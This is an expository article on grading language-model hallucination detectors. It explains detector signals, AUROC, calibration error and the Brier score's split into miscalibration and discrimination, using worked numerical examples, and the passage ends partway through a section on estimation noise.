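# Separating calibration from discrimination in hallucination detectors, and the errors that correct sourcing hides

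## What hallucination detectors measure and how they are graded

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text can be fluent and plausible but false. Researchers call such a factual error a hallucination, though some use the word for any statement that a given document does not support, even a true one. A hallucination detector scores how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong. Developers use these scores to hold back doubtful answers, send them to a human checker, or decide when the model should look something up before it replies.

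### What goes in and what comes out

At its simplest, a hallucination detector is a function of a question and an answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, defines this function as $G(Q, A)$, which should equal 1 when the answer $A$ to the question $Q$ is a hallucination and 0 when it is truthful. In practice, most detectors return a score, and whoever deploys one picks the cut-off above which an answer counts as suspect. Some detectors need only text, so they run on any commercial chat service. Others also need the probabilities the model gave its tokens, or its internal activations, which are available only to those who have the model's weights.

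A single score for a whole answer works when the answer is one word, but it is not much use for a biography with nine true sentences and one false one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, automatically split the text into 150 factual claims, and scored each claim separately. Text can be split into claims in different ways. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, with instructions that split one sentence about what photosynthesis consumes and produces into four claims. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers build hallucination benchmarks, treat the splitting as part of the detector because it determines what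 the detector checks and how many items go into the final score. Claim scores can easily be combined into a score for the answer, but tracing a bad answer score back to the faulty claim takes another method.

### Where the score comes from

A source signal measures whether a document supports the claim, often using an entailment model, a smaller language model that estimates whether one text must be true if another is. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes one such model, AlignScore, which splits the document into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the claim into sentences. It computes the probability that each sentence is "aligned" with each chunk, keeps the highest probability for each sentence, and averages these across the sentences.

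The result lies between 0 and 1, and intermediate values are common. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, a model claimed that the best time to harvest chestnuts was during their 10 to 30 day ripening window. The retrieved passage mentioned the window without calling it the best time, and the claim's AlignScore was 0.61. That value seems about right, but others do not. Wang and colleagues got 0.98 for a claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains typically reach "2,000 ft" and 0.02 for the same claim without the comma.

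A confidence signal measures the model's own certainty. The cheapest version comes free with the answer, because the model assigned each token $y_t$ a probability as it wrote. The product of these is the probability of the whole sequence, given the prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, while a single token at 0.9 gives 0.9, even though the model assigned every token the same probability. Many methods therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of summing them, which gives both answers the same score, equivalent to 0.9 per token. Perplexity, a standard measure, is a rescaling of that average. Farquhar and colleagues also normalise this way, though they concede that the practice has "little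 theoretical justification in the literature".

Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and the model's own proposed answer, offered it the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to "(A)", which they named P(True). The version that Farquhar and colleagues tested adds a list of other answers sampled from the model and up to 20 solved examples.

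A consistency signal measures how far repeated samples of the same answer agree in meaning. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so one question can bring several answers. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model in Farquhar and colleagues' paper sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Comparing the wording would not do as a test, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. Their measure, semantic entropy, starts by sampling several answers (ten in most of their experiments). It puts two answers into the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, and then takes the entropy over clusters:

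$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of cluster $c$. When token probabilities are not available, the share of samples in the cluster serves instead.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of Canada?" with "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". These answers form three clusters, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and an entropy of 1.04. Four different cities would have given 1.39. Four Torontos would have given 0, the lowest possible value, even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they built the measure for arbitrary errors and that it does not help with errors the model makes every time. The method can also flag correct answers. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1 October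 1998 in some samples and just to 1998 in others, the method counted two meanings and flagged the answer.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from a second language model acting as a judge. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, give the judge a question and an answer and accept three replies, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "I am not sure", which they convert to 1, 0 and 0.5. Their judges generally did worse than token probabilities or repeated sampling, and on one set of arithmetic problems they did barely better than guessing. But the judges were gpt-3.5 and gemini-1.0-pro, which are now outdated, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

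These signals can conflict. In the Canada example, suppose that a retrieval system, which fetches documents and puts them in the model's prompt, has found a travel page that wrongly calls Toronto the capital, and the model answers "Toronto". AlignScore should be high, because the page entails the claim. Sequence probability will probably be high too. Fadeeva and colleagues cite earlier work in which models grew more confident in statements that appeared in the retrieved text, whether or not these were true. Fresh samples drawn with the page in the prompt will mostly repeat "Toronto", so semantic entropy stays low. A judge that learned the right capital in its own training will mark the answer wrong. The model's probability for the same tokens, recomputed without the page, might also be low. Fadeeva and colleagues call this signal parametric knowledge.

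If the page is instead a history of Toronto that never mentions a capital, and the model answers "Ottawa" from memory, every signal except the source signal may be reassuring. The source signal is misleading here because the answer is correct even though the page doesn't support it.

### Faithful and factual

A claim is faithful if the given source supports it, and factual if it is true. In the example above, "Toronto" is faithful but false, while "Ottawa" is factual but unfaithful.

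Some benchmarks label faithfulness to a source, and others label factual accuracy. RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers written from retrieved passages, sorts errors by whether they conflict with the passage or have no basis in it, so its labels concern faithfulness. Bouchard and Chauhan count any non-factual content as a hallucination and grade answers against an answer key. A detector built for one target can therefore score poorly on the other.

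In data from Fadeeva and colleagues, the same claims are labelled both for faithfulness to the retrieved passages and for truth. Of the claims that Llama 3B Instruct, a small open model, wrote in long answers, 62.6% were unfaithful to the passages and 5.8% were false. The gap is partly due to the prompt, which told the model to take half its claims from the passages and half from its own knowledge. Even so, a detector that flagged every unsupported claim would have flagged many true ones.

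### Three numbers for grading a detector

The share of wrong answers in a test set is its base rate. In the example just given, it is about 6% if "wrong" means false and about 63% if it means unfaithful. The base rate also varies by model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Fadeeva and colleagues' figures imply that about a third of Llama 3B's gradable answers were wrong, compared with nearly three quarters for Falcon 3B, another small model. The base rate describes the test rather than the detector, but a detector's grades are hard to interpret without it.

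AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector tells wrong answers from right ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, given one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the detector will rate the wrong one as more likely to be wrong. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers have error scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six wrong-right pairs, and AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

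Even so, an AUROC describes how a detector performs on a particular test. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.70 for P(True). On the question-answering sets in Li and colleagues' comparison, with Llama 3.1 8B, the order was reversed by almost the same margin: semantic entropy scored 0.63, and a true-or-false self-evaluation of the same kind as P(True) scored 0.72. The studies used different models and datasets, and Li and colleagues drew five samples per question where Farquhar and colleagues drew ten. The averages alone don't show which difference caused the reversal. Belikova and Rykov conclude that such scores can be compared directly only when the tests use similar enough labels, units and data.

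AUROC does not depend on the size of the scores. If all five scores in the small example are halved, it is still 0.83, although an answer scored as 80% likely to be wrong is now scored as 40%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a model that raises all its confidences by an equal amount. Some researchers choose AUROC for this reason. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale, and agreement among a few samples gives only a coarse scale.

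Expected calibration error, or ECE, is about the numbers themselves. If a model is 40% confident in each of a group of answers, 40% of the group should be right. To compute ECE, sort the answers into $B$ groups with similar confidence (one minus the error score), take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting by group size:

$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

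where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $b$. Say a detector puts 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 50%, and that 40 of the first group and 30 of the second turn out right. Accuracy is then 80% and 60%. Each gap is 10 points, and ECE is 0.10.

A detector can have a perfect ECE and still fail to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In this example, 30 of the 100 answers are wrong, so a detector that gives every answer an error score of 0.3 matches the average error rate and has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. A detector can also rank the answers perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If it gives each wrong answer a score of 0.03 and each right one 0.02, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is about 0.28 with all the scores in one group.

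Real signals come surprisingly close to these caricatures. Fadeeva and colleagues report both calibration and ranking for six single signals on Llama 3B's long answers, with factual truth as the target. P(True) had the worst ECE, 0.94, because it assigned almost no probability of truth to claims that were nearly all true, but it was the best at ranking false claims ahead of true ones. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.117, where a random order scores about the base rate, 0.06. Perplexity had the best ECE, 0.18, but ranked the claims no better than chance, with an area of 0.056. The test set held only about seventy false claims, so the exact order of the six signals should not carry much weight, but the contrast between P(True) and perplexity is well outside the paper's margins of error.

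It would be a mistake to discard P(True) and keep perplexity because of their ECE. P(True)'s probabilities are badly wrong, but its ranking of the claims holds information, and a handful of graded answers might be enough to assign better probabilities without changing that ranking. Perplexity's ranking of these claims holds hardly any information, so relabelling its scores would not make them informative. Calibration and discrimination changed separately in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, where adding solved examples to the prompt mostly improved P(True)'s calibration and not its AUROC. They also reported the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which reflects both properties. A developer therefore cannot tell from a bad Brier score alone whether a detector's probabilities or its ranking is at fault.

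## How the Brier score splits into calibration and discrimination

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950, for weather forecasts stated as probabilities. To apply it to a detector, give each answer $i$ an outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and read the detector's error score $s_i$ as a probability of error. Over $N$ answers, the Brier score is

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - o_i)^2$$

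A lower Brier score is better. An error score of 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is wrong and 0.81 if it is right, while an error score of 0.5 gives 0.25 either way. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, "wrong" and "right", which doubles every figure. Some papers still use it, including *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018), so two published Brier scores may be on different scales.

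### Why the gap is squared

Suppose an answer has a true risk $q$ of being wrong and the detector gives it the score $p$. The expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on $p$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$, so the expected Brier score is lowest only when the detector reports the true risk. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other probability does as well.

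Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper. The unsquared gap $|s_i - o_i|$ is not proper at all. For an answer with a 20% risk of being wrong, a score of 0.2 gets an average penalty of 0.32 and a score of 0 gets only 0.2, so tuning a detector on this rule would push it towards scoring every such answer as safe. Counting the answers that fall on the wrong side of a 0.5 cut-off is proper but not strictly proper, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are treated the same. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and a score of 0 on a wrong answer gets an infinite penalty.

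### Murphy's identity

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. The split works when a detector uses only a few distinct scores, so that many answers share each one. Sort the answers into groups by score. Group $k$ holds $n_k$ answers, all with the score $s_k$, and a share $\bar o_k$ of them is wrong. The base rate is $\bar o$. Then

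$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The proof takes two steps, and Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give a version that rests on one trick, adding and subtracting the group's error rate. For an answer in group $k$, write the gap as $s_k - o_i = (s_k-\bar o_k) + (\bar o_k - o_i)$. Squaring this and adding up over the group gives

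$$\sum_{i\in k}(s_k-o_i)^2 = n_k(s_k-\bar o_k)^2 + 2(s_k-\bar o_k)\sum_{i\in k}(\bar o_k-o_i) + \sum_{i\in k}(\bar o_k-o_i)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. In the last sum, each of the $n_k\bar o_k$ wrong answers contributes $(1-\bar o_k)^2$ and each of the $n_k(1-\bar o_k)$ right ones contributes $\bar o_k^2$, which comes to $n_k\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)$ in all. Adding the groups together and dividing by $N$:

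$$BS = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-\bar o_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)$$

That already isolates miscalibration. What remains is the spread of outcomes inside the groups. The group error rates average to the base rate, so their variance is $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\bar o_k^2 - \bar o^2$, and this variance is the discrimination term. Substituting it gives

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k) = \bar o - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\bar o_k^2 = \bar o(1-\bar o) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2$$

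which is uncertainty minus discrimination, as the identity requires.

Miscalibration is zero when every score equals the error rate of the answers that received it. Discrimination is zero when all the groups have the same error rate, and it reaches its maximum, the uncertainty term, only when each group is entirely wrong or entirely right. Uncertainty depends only on the test set and peaks at 0.25, when half the answers are wrong.

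### A thousand answers

Say that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a detector uses three scores, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Error score | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Contribution to miscalibration | Contribution to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.05)² = 0.00125 | 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.01125 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.15)² = 0.03675 | 0.3 × (0.15 − 0.2)² = 0.00075 |
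| 0.9 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.65)² = 0.01250 | 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.2)² = 0.04050 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.0505 | 0.0525 |

Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.0505 − 0.0525 + 0.16 = 0.158. The squared gaps add up to 25 for the answers scored 0.1, 75 for those scored 0.5 and 58 for those scored 0.9. Dividing the total, 158, by the 1,000 answers also gives 0.158.

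A detector that gave every answer the base rate, 0.2, would have a Brier score of 0.16, so the detector in this example looks almost worthless on that score alone. But its AUROC is 0.828, near the top of the range that detectors usually reach on factual questions. The AUROC calculation compares each of the 200 wrong answers with each of the 800 right ones, which makes 160,000 pairs. Each of the 130 wrong answers at 0.9 outranks 730 right ones and ties with 70. Each of the 45 at 0.5 outranks 475 and ties with 255, and each of the 25 at 0.1 outranks none and ties with 475. Counting a tie as half a win gives 132,500 wins out of 160,000.

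The mismatch arises because the calibration and discrimination terms in the table almost cancel. The detector separates answers well, mostly because of the group at 0.9, but its scores are much too high, and the group at 0.5 causes nearly three quarters of the miscalibration.

Recalibration replaces 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with the observed error rates 0.05, 0.15 and 0.65. Miscalibration falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.16 − 0.0525 = 0.1075, about a third below the base-rate detector's score. The answers stay in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.828. The new Brier score is somewhat too low because it is computed on the same answers that supplied the error rates. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* demonstrates this bias.

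Relabelling the three scores could not bring the Brier score below 0.1075 on these answers. The weather scientists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve a forecast's power to separate cases. A developer with this detector should therefore start by relabelling its scores. A developer whose detector had the same Brier score of 0.158 but was well calibrated would need a different signal.

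### Two meanings of discrimination

Forecasters call the miscalibration term "reliability" and the discrimination term "resolution". The name "reliability" can confuse newcomers because a reliability of zero is perfect, which is why Merkle and Hartman prefer "miscalibration".

Some forecasters use "discrimination" in a narrower sense. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, defines resolution as the ability to sort cases into subsets with different outcomes, and discrimination as the tendency to forecast an outcome more often when it occurs. Resolution is assessed by grouping cases by forecast and comparing their outcomes, whereas discrimination is assessed by grouping them by outcome and comparing their forecasts. Both come from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, factor by conditioning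 on either the forecast or the outcome. In the example, grouping by score shows that 5% of the answers with a score of 0.1 are wrong, while grouping by outcome shows that 12.5% of the wrong answers have a score of 0.1.

AUROC measures discrimination in the narrower sense, since it compares the scores of wrong answers with the scores of right ones. It does not depend on the base rate, whereas Murphy's discrimination term does. If the test set had ten times as many right answers, with the same spread of scores among them, AUROC would still be 0.828, but Murphy's term would drop from 0.0525 to 0.0020. The uncertainty term would shrink proportionally less, so discrimination would fall from 33% of uncertainty to 8%. A detector's discrimination terms are therefore not comparable between test sets with different base rates, even as shares of uncertainty.

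Merkle and Hartman also describe a split by Yates that needs no groups and measures separation by the covariance between scores and outcomes. In the example, the wrong answers have an average score of 0.71 and the right ones 0.30, and the covariance is 0.066. Recalibration would lower it to 0.0525 without changing the order of the answers. The covariance depends on both the scale of the scores and how well they separate wrong answers from right ones, so it is less useful for deciding what to repair.

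### The same split for other scoring rules

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves an identity of the same form for every strictly proper scoring rule, so the split does not depend on the Brier score's use of squared error. DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar identity for yes-or-no events in 1982, and Bröcker extended it to events with any finite number of outcomes.

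The proof uses two quantities. The entropy $e(q)$ is the expected cost of stating $q$ when $q$ is the true probability. The divergence $d(p,q)$ is the extra expected cost of stating $p$ instead. Writing $c$ for the true error rate among answers with the score $s$, and $\bar o$ for the base rate, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(s,c) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,d(\bar o,c) \;+\; e(\bar o)$$

For the Brier score, the divergence is $d(p,q)=(p-q)^2$ and the entropy is $e(q)=q(1-q)$, which gives Murphy's terms again. For the logarithmic score, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the entropy is Shannon entropy.

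With natural logarithms, the thousand answers give a miscalibration of 0.135, a discrimination of 0.145 and an uncertainty of 0.500, for a total of 0.490. As before, bad probabilities cancel almost all the benefit of a useful ranking. But Bröcker warns that when neither of two forecasts contains all the information in the other, which one scores better will plausibly depend on the scoring rule.

### When every score is different

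Most detectors return continuous scores, and few answers have the same score. Murphy's identity still holds in this case, but it is uninformative. Suppose five answers have error scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and those at 0.4 and 0.8 are wrong. Each group contains only one answer, so its error rate is 0 or 1. Discrimination therefore equals uncertainty, 0.24, as it would if the scores were five different random numbers. Miscalibration equals the whole Brier score, 0.162.

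The usual remedy is to sort the scores into bins, as for ECE, and treat each bin as a group. The result then depends on the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots the calibration of 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three plots differ drastically.

Their alternative, CORP, starts from another way of writing Murphy's terms. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, showed that both terms are differences between Brier scores. Let $BS_{\text{recal}}$ be the Brier score after recalibration and $BS_{\text{base}}$ the score of a detector that always gives the base rate. Then

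$$\text{miscalibration} = BS - BS_{\text{recal}}, \qquad \text{discrimination} = BS_{\text{base}} - BS_{\text{recal}}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = BS_{\text{base}}$$

In the thousand-answer example, the three terms are 0.158 − 0.1075, 0.16 − 0.1075 and 0.16. Written this way, the split requires a method of recalibration but no groups.

CORP uses isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing map from scores to probabilities with the smallest squared error. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this map by sorting the answers by score and averaging neighbouring outcomes that are out of order. In score order, the outcomes of the five answers are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 marks a wrong answer. The wrong answer at 0.4 comes before a right one at 0.6, so both get the average of their outcomes, 0.5. The recalibrated scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with a Brier score of 0.10. Miscalibration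 is therefore 0.062, discrimination 0.14 and uncertainty 0.24.

Pooling creates bins, but the data determine their boundaries. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with nearly the same title, points out that each flat stretch of the fitted curve can serve as a bin whose value is the observed event rate.

Pooling also creates ties. In the five-answer example, it turns a wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which counts as half a win, so AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.92. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* that a non-decreasing map can change AUROC only by creating ties. The map in the thousand-answer example creates none, so AUROC stays the same.

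Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, for every proper scoring rule, CORP's miscalibration and discrimination terms are never negative, and its three terms combine to give exactly the average score. If a detector uses a few distinct scores and the error rate never falls as the score rises, CORP's terms for the Brier score equal Murphy's, as they do in the thousand-answer example.

When the error rate falls anywhere as the score rises, the two methods disagree. The extreme case is a detector that works backwards, giving 0 to all 200 wrong answers and 1 to all 800 right ones. Its Brier score is 1 and its AUROC is 0. Murphy's discrimination term is still at its maximum, 0.16, because the groups are perfectly separated and, as Prati and Johari point out, the term does not depend on direction. CORP cannot reverse the order of the scores, so it fits a constant 0.2, which gives a discrimination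 of 0 and a miscalibration of 0.84. CORP's result is more useful to anyone who intends to hold back the highest-scoring answers, though someone looking for any information in a signal might prefer Murphy's and then reverse the scores.

The Niamey forecasts show what the split can reveal in real data. The last column follows from the others.

| Rain forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score after recalibration |
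|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble of weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.20 |
| Same ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| Forecast from past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| Statistical model fitted to data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.19 |

A forecast that always stated the base rate would have scored 0.244. The ensemble scored worse than that and came last, but it separated wet days from dry ones better than two of the other three forecasts. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration, but it also reduced discrimination from 0.044 to 0.030. A relabelling that kept the order of the days would have left discrimination at 0.044. The table covers only 86 days, so its small differences mean little, though the ensemble's miscalibration stands out.

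Researchers disagree about whether the recalibration method should be a free choice. Siegert treats it as one and shows that it changes how the Brier score splits. For 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the last one, recalibrating by bins gave a miscalibration of 0.022 and a discrimination of 0.125, while logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, gave 0.010 and 0.113. The Brier score was 0.139 both times. Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that everyone should use the isotonic fit. Their case is strong for comparing detectors, because with a fixed method researchers can't make their detector look better calibrated by choosing a weaker one.

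### Grouping loss

After recalibration, the detector in the thousand-answer example still has a Brier score of 0.1075. We cannot tell from its scores whether a better detector could achieve a lower one. Of the 300 answers it scored 0.5, 15% are wrong. Each may have carried a 15% risk of being wrong, or the detector may have given the same score to mostly quite safe answers and a few very doubtful ones.

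Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the loss from such mixing grouping loss. Let $c$ again be the error rate among answers with the same score, and let $q$ be the risk of error given everything known about the question and the answer. For the Brier score,

$$\mathbb{E}(s-o)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(s-c)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(c-q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,q(1-q)}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

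In their example, half of all cases have a risk of 0.9 and half a risk of 0.1, and a predictor gives every case 0.5. Half of the cases turn out positive, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.25, the sum of a grouping loss of 0.4² = 0.16 and an irreducible part of 0.09. A predictor that gave each case its true risk would score 0.09.

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all samples agree, so it gives the same score to a correct answer and to an error that every sample repeats. If 95% of zero-entropy answers are right, recalibration gives each of them an error score of 0.05, including the wrong ones. The scores are then perfectly calibrated, but the detector is no better at finding the repeated errors.

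Grouping loss plus the irreducible part equals uncertainty minus discrimination in Murphy's identity. The discrimination term may therefore be low either because the detector discards available information or because there was little to find. Scores and outcomes alone are not enough to tell which, because $q$ is unknown. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating $q$ with a stronger reference model, but the estimate is only as good as that model. The size of the irreducible part also depends on what information is available. An answer that seems equally likely to be right or wrong from its token probabilities may be plainly wrong to someone who has the right document.

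### What a second signal can add

The same reasoning gives the value of an extra signal. Let $c_1$ be the error rate given the detector's score, and $c_2$ the error rate given both that score and a second signal. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a chain identity for such nested levels of information, and for the Brier score it reads

$$\mathbb{E}(s-o)^2 = \mathbb{E}(s-c_1)^2 + \mathbb{E}(c_1-c_2)^2 + \mathbb{E}\,c_2(1-c_2)$$

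For other proper scoring rules, divergences replace the squares and the rule's entropy replaces $c_2(1-c_2)$. The term $\mathbb{E}(c_1-c_2)^2$ is the most that the second signal can lower the recalibrated Brier score. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the signal gives no information about errors beyond the score. On a finite test set, even a random signal will seem to add a little information.

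Suppose that a source check divides the 300 answers scored 0.5 into 200 that their documents support, of which 5 are wrong, and 100 that are unsupported, of which 40 are wrong. The 15% error rate splits into 2.5% for supported answers and 40% for unsupported ones. Discrimination increases by 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.025)² + 0.1 × (0.15 − 0.4)² = 0.0094, from 0.0525 to 0.0619, and the recalibrated Brier score falls from 0.1075 to 0.0981. If supported and unsupported answers had both had a 15% error rate, the gain would have been zero, however accurately the check judged support. The gain depends on how well a signal separates right from wrong answers that the existing score groups together, so a signal that discriminates well alone may add nothing to a similar one.

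Bröcker proves the matching result for whole forecasts: a forecast that contains all the information in another has at least as much resolution. But Bröcker notes that the more informative forecast can still score worse overall if the forecasts are miscalibrated.

The identity also assumes that the detector combines the two signals into the correct error rate $c_2$. Real composite detectors often average their signals instead, which can spoil calibration even when each signal is well calibrated, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and two calibrated signals each give every answer either 0.8 or 0.2 and make their mistakes independently of each other. When both give 0.8, the odds of an error are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, but their average is still 0.8. The Brier score is 0.16 for either signal alone, 0.131 for the average, and 0.118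 for the recalibrated average.

The average kept all the useful information in that example, but averaging can also lose some. It reduces several signals to one number, so answers whose separate signals differ can get the same score. If a useless signal has enough weight in the average, the composite will discriminate worse than the good signal does alone. Recalibrating the composite would not recover the lost information.

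### Low Brier scores and good calibration

By the identity, a Brier score can be low because miscalibration is small, because discrimination is large, or because the test set has a base rate close to 0 or 1. A low score alone therefore doesn't establish good calibration, though many people read it that way. *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists this among five common misreadings in medical research.

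A difference in base rates can affect the Brier score more than the quality of the predictions does. Hoessly simulated predictions of osteoporosis and smoking based on data in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Predictions that overstated every person's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.064, while predictions equal to each person's true risk of smoking had a median of 0.168. The flawed predictions scored far better because most people's risk of osteoporosis is close to zero, where even correct predictions have less expected error.

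The same happens with detectors. In Fadeeva and colleagues' data, 5.8% of the claims that Llama 3B Instruct made in long answers were false. A detector that gave every claim an error score of 0.2 would have a Brier score of 0.075, less than half the 0.158 of the detector in the thousand-answer example. But it would overstate the risk more than threefold and could not distinguish false claims from true ones.

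Comparing detectors on the same answers fixes the uncertainty term, so differences in base rate can't affect the comparison. It is still unclear, however, how much of each Brier score comes from miscalibration and how much from discrimination. Two detectors with equal scores must have the same difference between miscalibration and discrimination, so, as Merkle and Hartman point out, neither can be better on both. In one of Hoessly's simulations, true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and perfect predictions scored about 0.166. Raising every prediction by 0.1 increased the score to 0.176, and so did moving each prediction up or down by 0.1 at random. When every prediction is raised, events happen about ten percentage points less often than predicted, and recalibration would recover most of the loss. When predictions are moved at random, a prediction of 60% covers equal numbers of people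 with true risks of 50% and 70%, and about 60% of them have the event. Calibration is therefore nearly perfect, and the loss is in discrimination, which recalibration can't improve.

Hoessly recommends reporting a measure of calibration alongside the Brier score. For a detector, the miscalibration and discrimination terms do this in the same units as the score. They also guard against another misreading on the list, that a Brier score close to the base-rate value means the model is useless. Hoessly explains that true risks may all lie near the base rate, in which case even perfect predictions can score only slightly better than that value. The thousand-answer example shows another possible reason, that a large miscalibration term cancels out an equally large discrimination term.

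Even when split into calibration and discrimination, the Brier score treats overstated and understated risks alike. For an event with a true risk of 10%, a prediction of 0 has an expected score of 0.1 and a prediction of 25% has 0.1125 (lower is better), so the prediction that rules the event out scores better. A reviewer who checks only answers with a high error score might well prefer the 25%, depending on how much harm a missed error does.

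## What can go wrong in estimating the two parts

Developers estimate the error rates in Murphy's formula from a sample of graded answers. Another thousand answers from the same model would give slightly different rates. The miscalibration and discrimination terms both square such differences, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

### Noise in small groups

Let $c_k$ be the error rate that group $k$ would show over an unlimited supply of answers. The observed rate $\bar o_k$ scatters around it with variance $c_k(1-c_k)/n_k$, so on average

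$$\mathbb{E}(s_k-\bar o_k)^2 = (s_k-c_k)^2 + \frac{c_k(1-c_k)}{n_k}$$

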